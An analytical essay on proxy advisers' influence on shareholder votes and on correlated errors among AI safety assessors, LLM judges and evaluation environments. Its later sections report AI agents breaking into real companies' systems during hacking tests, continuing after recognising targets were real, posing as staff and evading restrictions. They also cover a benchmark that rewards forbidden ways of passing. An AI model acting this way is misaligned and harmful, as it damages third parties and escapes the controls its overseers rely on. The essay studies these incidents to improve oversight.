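A company that expects ISS to oppose its pay plan can change the plan first. ISS then recommends a vote in favour, shareholders approve the plan, and a study of votes detects no influence. Larcker and colleagues looked for these early changes in a 2015 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*.

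A 2013 draft by Larcker and colleagues covers 2,008 American companies that faced their first compulsory vote on pay in 2011. They read 733 official filings in which these companies announced changes to executive pay in the eight months before sending out their voting papers. In 297 of the filings, from 275 companies, at least one change matched what the advisers' published guidelines favoured, such as tying share awards to performance. In a comparison sample of 733 filings from 2006 to 2010, the number was 201. If companies would otherwise have made such changes at the earlier rate, about 96 of the 297 filings were additional. For comparison, ISS opposed about 260 of the 2,008 pay plans.

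The new vote could have led boards to tidy up their pay plans even without ISS. But the changes were more common at companies that failed a pay-for-performance test modelled on the advisers' own, and at companies whose shareholders tended to side with ISS against management. Neither factor made a significant difference in the earlier filings. Larcker and colleagues also cite a survey in which more than 70% of directors and executives said the advisers' policies or guidance had influenced their pay plans. Disney, for example, first urged shareholders to disregard ISS's opposition, then removed the feature ISS opposed. ISS reversed its recommendation the same day.

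It is less certain whether the changes did any harm. On the filing day, risk-adjusted shareholder returns were 0.44 percentage points lower for each change that fitted the guidelines. Larcker and colleagues conclude that the guidelines led boards to make decisions that reduced their companies' value. They found no such loss in the earlier filings, but the difference between the two periods just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (t = −1.91, where about −1.96 is needed). Investors may also have taken a change as a sign that the board feared losing the vote, in which case the fall in price partly reflects that news.

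This is still the closest these studies come to evidence of undue influence, because companies that followed the guidelines appear to have done worse as a result. The evidence that they changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the change was a mistake.

### The advisers' defence

ISS argues that its recommendations match investors' votes because its policies rest on principles that many investors already hold. It surveys investors every year before revising its guidelines. It has also long offered separate guidelines for union pension funds, public pension funds and socially responsible investors, and it helps subscribers write their own. On this view, a fund that always votes with ISS may have chosen the policy it wanted.

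Choi and colleagues found some support for this. They found no feature of a director or company that ISS treated as a fault but shareholders treated as a merit. The four advisers they studied often disagreed, which gave investors a real choice. Choi and colleagues describe ISS mainly as an agent that gathers the information its subscribers care about. *Proxy Advisory Firms*, a theoretical article in the *Journal of Finance*, quotes the related argument that institutional investors are sophisticated and free to decide how they use advice. Cappucci (2020), in *The Proxy War Against Proxy Advisors*, goes further, arguing that the critics' real target is shareholders who vote against management.

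The defence is weaker for the pay screen of 2010 and 2011. If investors had shared ISS's interest in the industry median, support should still have fallen at the median after ISS dropped the rule. It did not, so on this point the guidelines shaped the votes instead of reflecting investors' existing views. A custom policy reduces a fund's dependence on ISS's judgement but not on its data. A fund with its own attendance rule would still vote wrongly if ISS had recorded attendance incorrectly.

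A wide choice of policies also does not help a fund that does not care how it votes. Choi and colleagues accept that an adviser could have complete power over such a fund, limited only by the adviser's need to keep more attentive subscribers who receive the same recommendation. Custom policies could weaken this limit, because attentive subscribers would no longer check the recommendations that inattentive funds follow.

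### What has changed since 2025

The advisers' influence may now be smaller than in these studies. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would stop basing recommendations on a single benchmark policy, the standard guidelines it applies for subscribers who do not choose their own. It kept the benchmark for 2026 (EIN Presswire, *Key Considerations for the 2026 Proxy Season*). In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business stopped using proxy advisers for its American votes. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) reports that companies can no longer predict vote results as confidently from the advisers' policies, partly because the largest index fund managers have also stopped voting as a bloc.

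The US government has been trying to reduce the advisers' power, with mixed success. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) sets out the main steps. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that voting advice is not a "solicitation" of votes, which removed the SEC's main legal basis for regulating it. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into ISS and Glass Lewis that November. In a December executive order, President Trump told the SEC to consider whether the advisers should register as investment advisers. He also told the Department of Labor to examine whether advice that serves political or other non-financial aims is compatible with pension managers' duties. The department has since issued a release that creates new duties under federal pension law. The advisers have won court cases against state laws that restrict them.

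The Justice Department has also withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take enforcement action against ISS, citing concerns about market concentration, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. In September 2026 ISS asked a federal court to reject an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes, according to the company's own account, ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). Such records could show how often each fund departs from its adviser's recommendations, which researchers have mostly had to infer. But funds may be less willing to depart from those recommendations if they expect the government to examine their choices.

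### Applying these designs to AI safety assessors

Malenko and Shen's method needs an assessor with a sharp threshold and many cases close to it. The AI Safety Index has thresholds between its letter grades, but its nine companies are far too few cases, and so are METR's fifteen evaluation reports. Malenko and Shen's estimate had a wide margin of error even with 403 votes. The method could become useful if one assessor applied a single pass mark to hundreds of business AI systems. A researcher would need the unrounded scores, the exact rule, and a record of what insurers or customers decided about each system, including the ones they turned down.

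Choi and colleagues compared people who saw a recommendation with people who did not, and that method would be easier to adapt. With dated records from enough customers, a researcher could compare their decisions before and after OpenAI published the summary of METR and Redwood's review. But OpenAI was fixing the faults at about the same time, so a customer who became more confident might have been responding to the repairs.

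The search for early compliance looks the most practical, because the Future of Life Institute publishes its indicators. A researcher could record when each developer adopted each practice, then check whether developers adopted practices faster after the Index began to grade them than similar practices it did not grade. Nine companies and 37 indicators give 333 combinations per edition, although results from the same company are not independent. The researcher would need dated copies of the companies' policies and would have to exclude any practice that a new law required at about the same time. METR's influence on developers' safety policies would be harder to measure this way, because the developers may have reached the same view of the risks on their own.

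It is unclear whether anyone has yet estimated how far an AI safety assessor's guidelines shape decisions. To judge such an estimate, a reader would need to know what the parties relying on the assessor would have done without its verdict, and how the researcher knows that.

An insurer can measure its own dependence on an assessor without waiting for outside research. It could randomly divide its underwriters into three groups and give each group the same set of past or invented applications. One group would see no material from the assessor, another would see the assessor's evidence without the conclusion, and the third would see the full report. If the report is favourable and the groups approve 50%, 60% and 75% of applications, the evidence has raised approvals by 10 percentage points and the conclusion has raised them by another 15. The insurer would need about 150 independent decisions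 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point difference. It could also include a few reports with a deliberate mistake to see how many underwriters notice.

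## Estimating how one error spreads across clients

The underwriter experiment measures how readily the insurer's staff would act on a mistake in METR's report. The insurer's losses also depend on how many developers that mistake affects at once.

If an assessor gives verdicts on 20 clients and each verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, one verdict will be wrong on average. This is true whether the errors are unrelated or share a cause, because the average is the sum of the 20 individual chances.

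The chance that ten or more of the 20 verdicts are wrong is about 1 in 100 million if the errors are independent, but 5% if they are fully shared, because the verdicts are then all right or all wrong together. If each wrong verdict cost the insurer $10 million, its average loss would be $10 million in both cases, but with fully shared errors it would have a 5% chance of losing $200 million.

### Between independent and fully shared errors

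Most assessors will fall somewhere between these extremes. The error correlation, c, measures how strongly a mistake in one verdict predicts a mistake in another, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If an assessor gives n verdicts and each has a probability p of being wrong, the variance of the number of wrong verdicts is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors. Correlation multiplies that variance by the part in brackets. With 20 clients, this multiplier rises from 1 at c = 0 to 20 at c = 1.

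To calculate the chance of a mass failure from the variance, the insurer has to assume something about how the errors are shared. The table uses the simple assumption that, with probability c, a single cause decides all 20 verdicts, and that otherwise each verdict is right or wrong independently.

| Error correlation | Standard deviation of the number wrong | Chance that none is wrong | Chance that ten or more are wrong |
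|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 36% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 54% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 95% | 5% |

Other assumptions give different results for the same correlation. If the assessor's error rate varies from one round of assessments to the next, following a beta distribution, the chance of ten or more wrong verdicts at c = 0.3 is 2.5% instead of 1.5%. Both figures are more than a million times the chance for independent errors.

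The third column shows why a good track record can mislead. Suppose the assessor repeats the exercise every year for five years, and every error comes to light. The chance of a spotless record is 0.6% if errors are independent and 77% if they are fully shared, even with a new chance of a mistake each year. The insurer would therefore probably see no errors from an assessor whose errors are fully shared, even though that assessor is the more dangerous one.

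### What a second assessor adds

The same measure applies when two assessors examine one client. Here, c is how strongly a miss by one assessor predicts a miss by the other. If each misses a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

p² + cp(1 − p)

This is the equal-skill case of a formula that *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies to audits of AI agents. If each assessor misses 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when c = 0, and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% do when c = 0.5. At c = 0.5, the second assessor therefore misses 55% of the faults that the first one misses.

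A weaker second assessor can therefore be the better choice. If it missed 30% of faults but its errors were independent of the first's, both assessors would miss only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of faults. It would be more useful than the expert whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's as long as it missed fewer than 55% of faults.

Adding a third assessor of the same kind may achieve very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which a common cause, such as a shared tool, makes all assessors miss some faults together, while their other misses are independent. In the example with p = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the common cause makes everyone miss 5.3% of all faults. A third assessor would reduce the chance that everyone misses a fault from 5.5% to 5.3%, and adding more could not bring it below the share due to the common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that removing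 every shared tool would not guarantee independence, because some faults are hard for anyone to find.

This assumes that the relying party acts on a warning from either assessor. If the client can show only the more favourable verdict (a form of rating shopping), the chance of a false pass with two independent assessors is 19%, nearly twice the chance with one.

To estimate c, the insurer needs cases where it knows the right answer, since two assessors who agree may both be right. Suppose two assessors examine the same systems, which have 200 known faults. Each misses 20 faults, including 11 that the other also misses. The joint miss rate is 11/200 = 0.055, so c = (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. If they had missed only two of the same faults, c would be 0. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few misses, and the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.7.

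### Separate teams, common mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program version to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, because the expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

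*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

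Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the common faults they had analysed occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that the specification was not to blame.

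Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered one small program, and in the original paper Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

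Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as programmers. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues also traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered sound.

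Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group of three failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. A second AI safety assessor may help in the same way, by catching the first one's slips without correcting a mistaken belief that both hold.

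The comparison is imperfect because the programmers all worked from one specification, whereas AI safety assessors often write their own guidelines, which could make their errors less alike. Their situation would be closer to the programmers' if a regulator required all assessors to use the same standard.

### Language models make many of the same mistakes

Errors can also spread through the language models that assessors use to analyse results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some agreement beyond that is expected even from unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more plausible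 than the others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models as judges. Nine models from seven developers each answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average error correlation between the models was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

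n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

which for nine judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

Shared difficulty explains only part of this. Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, which accounted for about 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Kohli also estimated that ten people answering such questions would be equivalent to four to six independent votes, though this treats the people as interchangeable. All the tests used tasks with a fixed set of answers, so the correlation could differ when a model reads a long record and writes a report on it.

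Studies of other tasks agree that the errors are correlated, but not on whether a panel of models is worth having:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
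- *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still did better than any of its members. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families.
- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

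A panel can do worse than its best member because weaker members that make the same mistakes outvote it. But an assessor can identify the best member only if it already knows many of the right answers. Otherwise, a panel may still be the safer choice, and the last two studies suggest choosing its models from different families.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies. That gives little reason to expect the newer models to be more independent of each other, since Kim and colleagues found the strongest agreement among the most accurate models.

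Shared mistakes are especially hard to see when a model has also written the answer key, because any mistake the judges share with that model counts as correct. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 AI judges on three datasets. The average correlation between judges was 0.49 on the two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on the one labelled by GPT-4. The datasets differ in other ways, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

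### Handing the analysis to AI agents

The review of the July 2026 attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face shows why assessors delegate despite these problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

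The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to accept the analysis as it was. They missed some of its errors for some time and expect others remain. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have read that much material in the time available.

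GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under review. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran it, and most or all of the rest ran an internal OpenAI model. The investigators found that their analysis agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading, which may have made its reasoning and deception look too innocent. They saw no case of GPT-5.6 Sol misleading them on purpose, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

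Having several agents check each other would have been a weak safeguard if they all ran GPT-5.6 Sol, because their errors would probably be highly correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate an example in which a company's internal team audits an AI agent with a second agent from the same model family. The audit reports only 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle find. This figure illustrates how serious the problem could be, but it depends on assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first's.

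Whether such errors reach other clients depends on which model the assessor uses for each. If METR read every developer's records with GPT-5.6 Sol, one blind spot in that model could affect all its verdicts. If it used each developer's own model, its errors would probably be less correlated between clients, but METR and the developer would be more likely to miss the same faults. METR could address both problems by having a model from an unrelated developer read the same records and giving people the passages where the two analyses disagree, though this would not catch mistakes that both models make.

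### When the yardstick is wrong

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a mistake it had recently fixed in the statistical model behind these estimates. The mistake concerned regularisation, which keeps the statistical model from fitting its data too closely. The fix lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20% and those for earlier models by less.

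METR disclosed the mistake itself and lists the correction among its publications. It first released time horizon data in March 2025, so the mistake can have affected published estimates for at most about a year.

For any one model, a 20% error is small next to METR's own margin of error. In the January 2026 version of the measure, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. But much of that margin reflects chance variation, which partly cancels out across many models. The regularisation mistake raised the estimates for recent models, so averaging over them would not have removed it.

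METR's task lengths are another possible source of shared error. METR says it timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. If those estimates are too long, the time horizon of every model that can do such tasks will also be too long. Nobody has shown that the estimates are too long, but if they were, a second assessor using the same tasks and times would not detect the error.

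A faulty benchmark can also favour some models over others. ExploitGym is the hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to the benchmark's creators, about 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. A model that follows the rules can therefore score at most about 60% to 70%. A model that finds a forbidden way to pass could score higher unless the scoring catches it, so the fault could reward the behaviour that a safety assessor most needs to detect.

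### Comparable results and pass thresholds

Giving each client its own guidelines would still have drawbacks, since results from different tests are hard to compare. Shared guidelines also make mistakes easier to fix. METR could correct many models' time horizons in one update, whereas 20 unrelated mistakes would each have to be found separately.

A uniform error may not matter for some decisions. If a test overstates every model's time horizon by a quarter, models with true horizons of 8, 6 and 4 hours appear to have horizons of 10, 7.5 and 5 hours. A customer who wants to know which model is the most capable still gets the right answer.

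Rankings become unreliable when the error is larger for some clients than for others. Suppose a newer model's estimated horizon is 10 hours and an older one's is 9, and a correction reduces the first by 20% and the second by 5%. The new figures are 8 hours and about 8.6 hours, so the order reverses. METR's correction was uneven in this way, although that does not show that any two models changed places. The mistake had inflated recent results more than early ones, so it also made capabilities appear to grow faster than they had.

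Kim and colleagues found a different kind of uneven error when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, while more accurate models scored too low. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company, which could put a weaker model from that company ahead of a slightly better competitor.

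An error that affects every model equally can still do serious damage when a test has a pass threshold. Suppose that a developer must add safeguards if its model scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous capability, and that the test gives every model a score 10 points too low. Five models with true scores of 30, 45, 52, 55 and 58 would score 20, 35, 42, 45 and 48. The ranking would be correct, but three of the five models would get a false pass. An error in the other direction would make developers add safeguards they did not need, which is wasteful but less dangerous. METR's mistake was of this second kind, since it made recent models look more capable than they were.

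The number of false passes depends on how many clients are close to the threshold. Developers of the most advanced models may have similar scores because their models have similar abilities. They may also aim to score just on the safe side of a published threshold, as companies changed their executives' pay plans to suit ISS.

The insurer can estimate its exposure by adding a plausible error to every score and counting how many verdicts change. If adding 10 points would turn 7 of 20 passes into fails, a single error of that size could give the insurer seven false passes at once. It should repeat the calculation for each threshold it relies on, because the same error could change no verdicts at one threshold and most of them at another.

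## Finding errors the assessor has not reported

An insurer that has estimated how many false passes one mistake could produce still does not know whether the assessor has made one.

### Why errors stay hidden

Confidentiality stops most readers from checking an assessor's work, and a client can also limit what the assessor examines. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July 2026. METR (2026) notes that earlier incidents from training were out of scope, as was OpenAI's own investigation. Such disclosures help by telling readers what the assessors did not examine. Apollo has promised to include in its reports on OpenAI the questions it could not assess. Under the terms thezvi quotes, if OpenAI declines to attest to something Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can report the refusal.

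Accidents expose few of the models that an assessor has wrongly passed. Suppose such a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident. It has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without one, and the developer will probably have replaced it long before then. Even when something happens, tracing it can take months. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack a government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

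Clients have little reason to challenge a false pass, so most errors found through disputes will be unfair fails. An insurer that looked only at disputes would therefore underestimate the number of false passes. A second verdict on the same system could reveal a false pass, but many systems have only one.

That often leaves the assessor to investigate itself. It decides whether to look, what counts as an error and when to publish. Some assessors report their own problems, as METR did with its time horizon mistake. By 7 August 2026, UK AISI had disclosed that AI agents acted outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July. But when an assessor reports no errors, an insurer does not know whether the assessor has looked for any.

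### How the fault in Irregular's tests came to light

A hacking assessment by Irregular usually involves thousands of simulations on several models and has a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, according to the company's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In the tests where the fault occurred, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test machines could in fact reach the internet, and in a few runs the models entered real organisations' systems, mostly believing them to be part of the exercise. The earliest incidents date to April 2026.

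Anthropic began searching its test records for such incidents only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It halted all its cyber tests the day it began searching and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

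It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Six of them had led to break-ins:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company that it had not targeted.
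- In one run, an internal research model entered another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI and Meta had also confirmed incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's model had compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular would not tell Martin whether any other clients were affected.

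*Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May* (McKay, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Google confirmed this on 18 September, having not disclosed it until the newspaper approached the company. Google explained that it did not regard the episode as an example of model misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had stopped in all three cases and had "acted appropriately".

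On 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that, because of a misunderstanding, Irregular had not set up the isolation controls as intended. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it "during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, since the first break-ins had happened about three months earlier.

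Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October, but the Associated Press does not link them to Irregular. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. On 23 October, it published its review of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July tests. Anthropic found that the model was very hard to turn away from its attack, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people.

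### Who told whom

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's search. Irregular is vaguer in its post, writing that it identified the problem "as part of our review" and mentioning work with a customer on it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told the developers concerned, including Anthropic, in late July.

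Most likely, Anthropic found the break-ins and told Irregular about them on 27 July, and Irregular then told the other three. Anthropic gives exact dates, and Irregular's post doesn't contradict them. If this is right, Google knew for about seven weeks before the public did.

The discovery therefore depended on one client deciding to search its records after an unrelated scandal. Four developers had used the tests, and any of them could have found the fault by checking its own runs.

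### One scenario or three

Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name without realising that it matched a real web domain, and some models targeted the real site. In one case, a model moved to another site with a similar name. This corresponds to the Opus 4.7 incident in Anthropic's account and to what OpenAI disclosed.

However, Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so the matching name explains only the first. Google's disclosure is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's account, because Irregular mentions two real sites and Gemini entered three. The site Irregular leaves out could have come from the same scenario, but Irregular does not say so in its post.

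Both companies may be describing the same events at different levels of detail. Irregular told Martin that the incidents involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", which could mean the open internet connection. All three of Anthropic's scenarios had that connection, but only one had the matching name.

If the matching name was the whole problem, other clients that never used that scenario were unaffected, but if the problem was the open connection, every client that used the environment should search its records. An insurer should assume the open connection was the problem until Irregular publishes a list of the affected setups, because Anthropic's account is more detailed and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its own models' break-ins.

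The published rates do not show whether any errors went unreported. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But Anthropic's total may include runs in other assessors' environments, while Irregular's covers several developers' models.

### Criticism of Irregular's explanation

CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details about how it had fixed the problem. Bloomberg notes that Lahav published an 11,000-word essay on the future of AI security in August without explaining what had gone wrong in the tests. Martin adds that Irregular's description of the incidents as unsophisticated conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths".

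Irregular mainly defends its timing by saying that it waited for its customers to comment publicly first, out of respect for their processes. This courtesy is reasonable, but it let the slowest client delay disclosure to everyone else. Irregular could have published the number of affected clients without naming them.

The company also defends its use of internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may miss what a model could do for them. Lahav and AISI both argue that some tests need controlled access. That is a good reason to design tests with it, but it does not explain why these machines were connected when the clients believed they were not.

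Irregular's explanation for not noticing the break-ins is stronger. They usually came late, after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of behaviour that looks like an attack because the model is supposed to attack something. Security specialists were still surprised, and several told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that AI laboratories should have had controls to spot such behaviour as it happened. Anthropic accepts part of the blame and says both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly.

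Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular, so the two accounts are not independent. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

### What the fault says about Irregular's verdicts

The case shows that one assessor can repeat the same fault in tests for four competing developers, and that the assessor, its clients and the victims can all miss it. It does not show how strongly errors correlate between those clients, because estimating that would require knowing how many other clients used the same environment without an incident.

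The fault was in containment, and it does not show that Irregular gave any model a false pass. None of the four developers has said that it changed a conclusion about a model's abilities, and six runs out of 141,006 are too few to have much effect on an average score.

The open connection could still have affected results in runs without a break-in. A model might have scored higher because it found useful information online, or failed a task it could have completed because it strayed onto a real website. A client could check by repeating some of the tests with the connection closed and comparing the scores.

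### The Trajectory Labs incident

Trajectory Labs, a second assessor, had a similar failure in October 2026, but it was discovered much faster. The assessor was testing whether agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when given an impossible task. It told the agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and never to give up.

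On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

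Epoch's staff spotted the activity themselves, whereas the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing for weeks or months. This may be partly because Epoch is a technical organisation and the agents sent it more than 36,000 requests in those three hours. Trajectory Labs also read its transcripts within a day.

The problem recurred even though it had been found quickly. The two organisations agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents got around the restrictions and reached the real website again. From 26 October Epoch consented to further experiments in which the agents had internet access. On 2 November Trajectory Labs suspended all its misalignment tests until it had assessed the risks.

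Trajectory Labs has admitted that it began testing without Epoch's permission, as Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports, and that it relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards. Epoch has not independently verified that the agents ran on Gemini. As with Irregular, the incident is weak evidence of whether the assessor's conclusions were right. The test was meant to measure the agents' behaviour.

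### Keeping records and logs

Five checks would make it easier to find errors the assessor has not reported. Record-keeping comes first because the other four depend on it. In July, Anthropic could trace incidents from April only because it had kept its transcripts.

For each test, the assessor and the client should both sign a short record of the setup before the first run. It should state:

- the model version and the exact instructions
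- which safeguards are on
- what the test machines can connect to
- which versions of the guidelines and tools the assessor is using
- who checked these settings, and how.

The last item would have mattered most in Irregular's case. The break-ins were rare, but the open connection was presumably there in every run on the affected machines, so trying to reach an outside website from one of them would have revealed it in minutes. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and agreeing on it with customers.

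Logs reveal problems that start after the test begins, but reading them takes a lot of staff time. Suppose that 10 runs in 100,000 involve a break-in, and that monitoring software flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff would have to examine about 5,010 runs to find the 10. A simpler alarm would go off whenever a machine contacted an address that was not in the signed record, however harmless the behaviour looked. This works well for sealed tests but less well for tests that need broad internet access.

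The setup record takes perhaps a few hours of staff time per test. Logs cost more to keep because they need secure storage, since they may contain confidential details of an unreleased model or, after an incident, data from a victim's systems. The insurer does not need to see the logs. It can make cover conditional on the developer keeping its own copy for a fixed period, such as two years, so that a later investigation does not depend on the assessor's copy.

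### Re-performing a sample

A second party can reanalyse the assessor's evidence to catch scoring mistakes, misread transcripts and unsupported conclusions, but this cannot reveal faults in the evidence itself. Someone who rescored Irregular's results without checking the machines could have agreed with every verdict and missed the open connection.

A random sample of verdicts is more likely to reveal errors when they are common. If 10% of an assessor's verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one wrong verdict. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%. An error shared by every verdict is easier to find, because redoing any one of them would reveal it, provided the second party does not use the same faulty tool.

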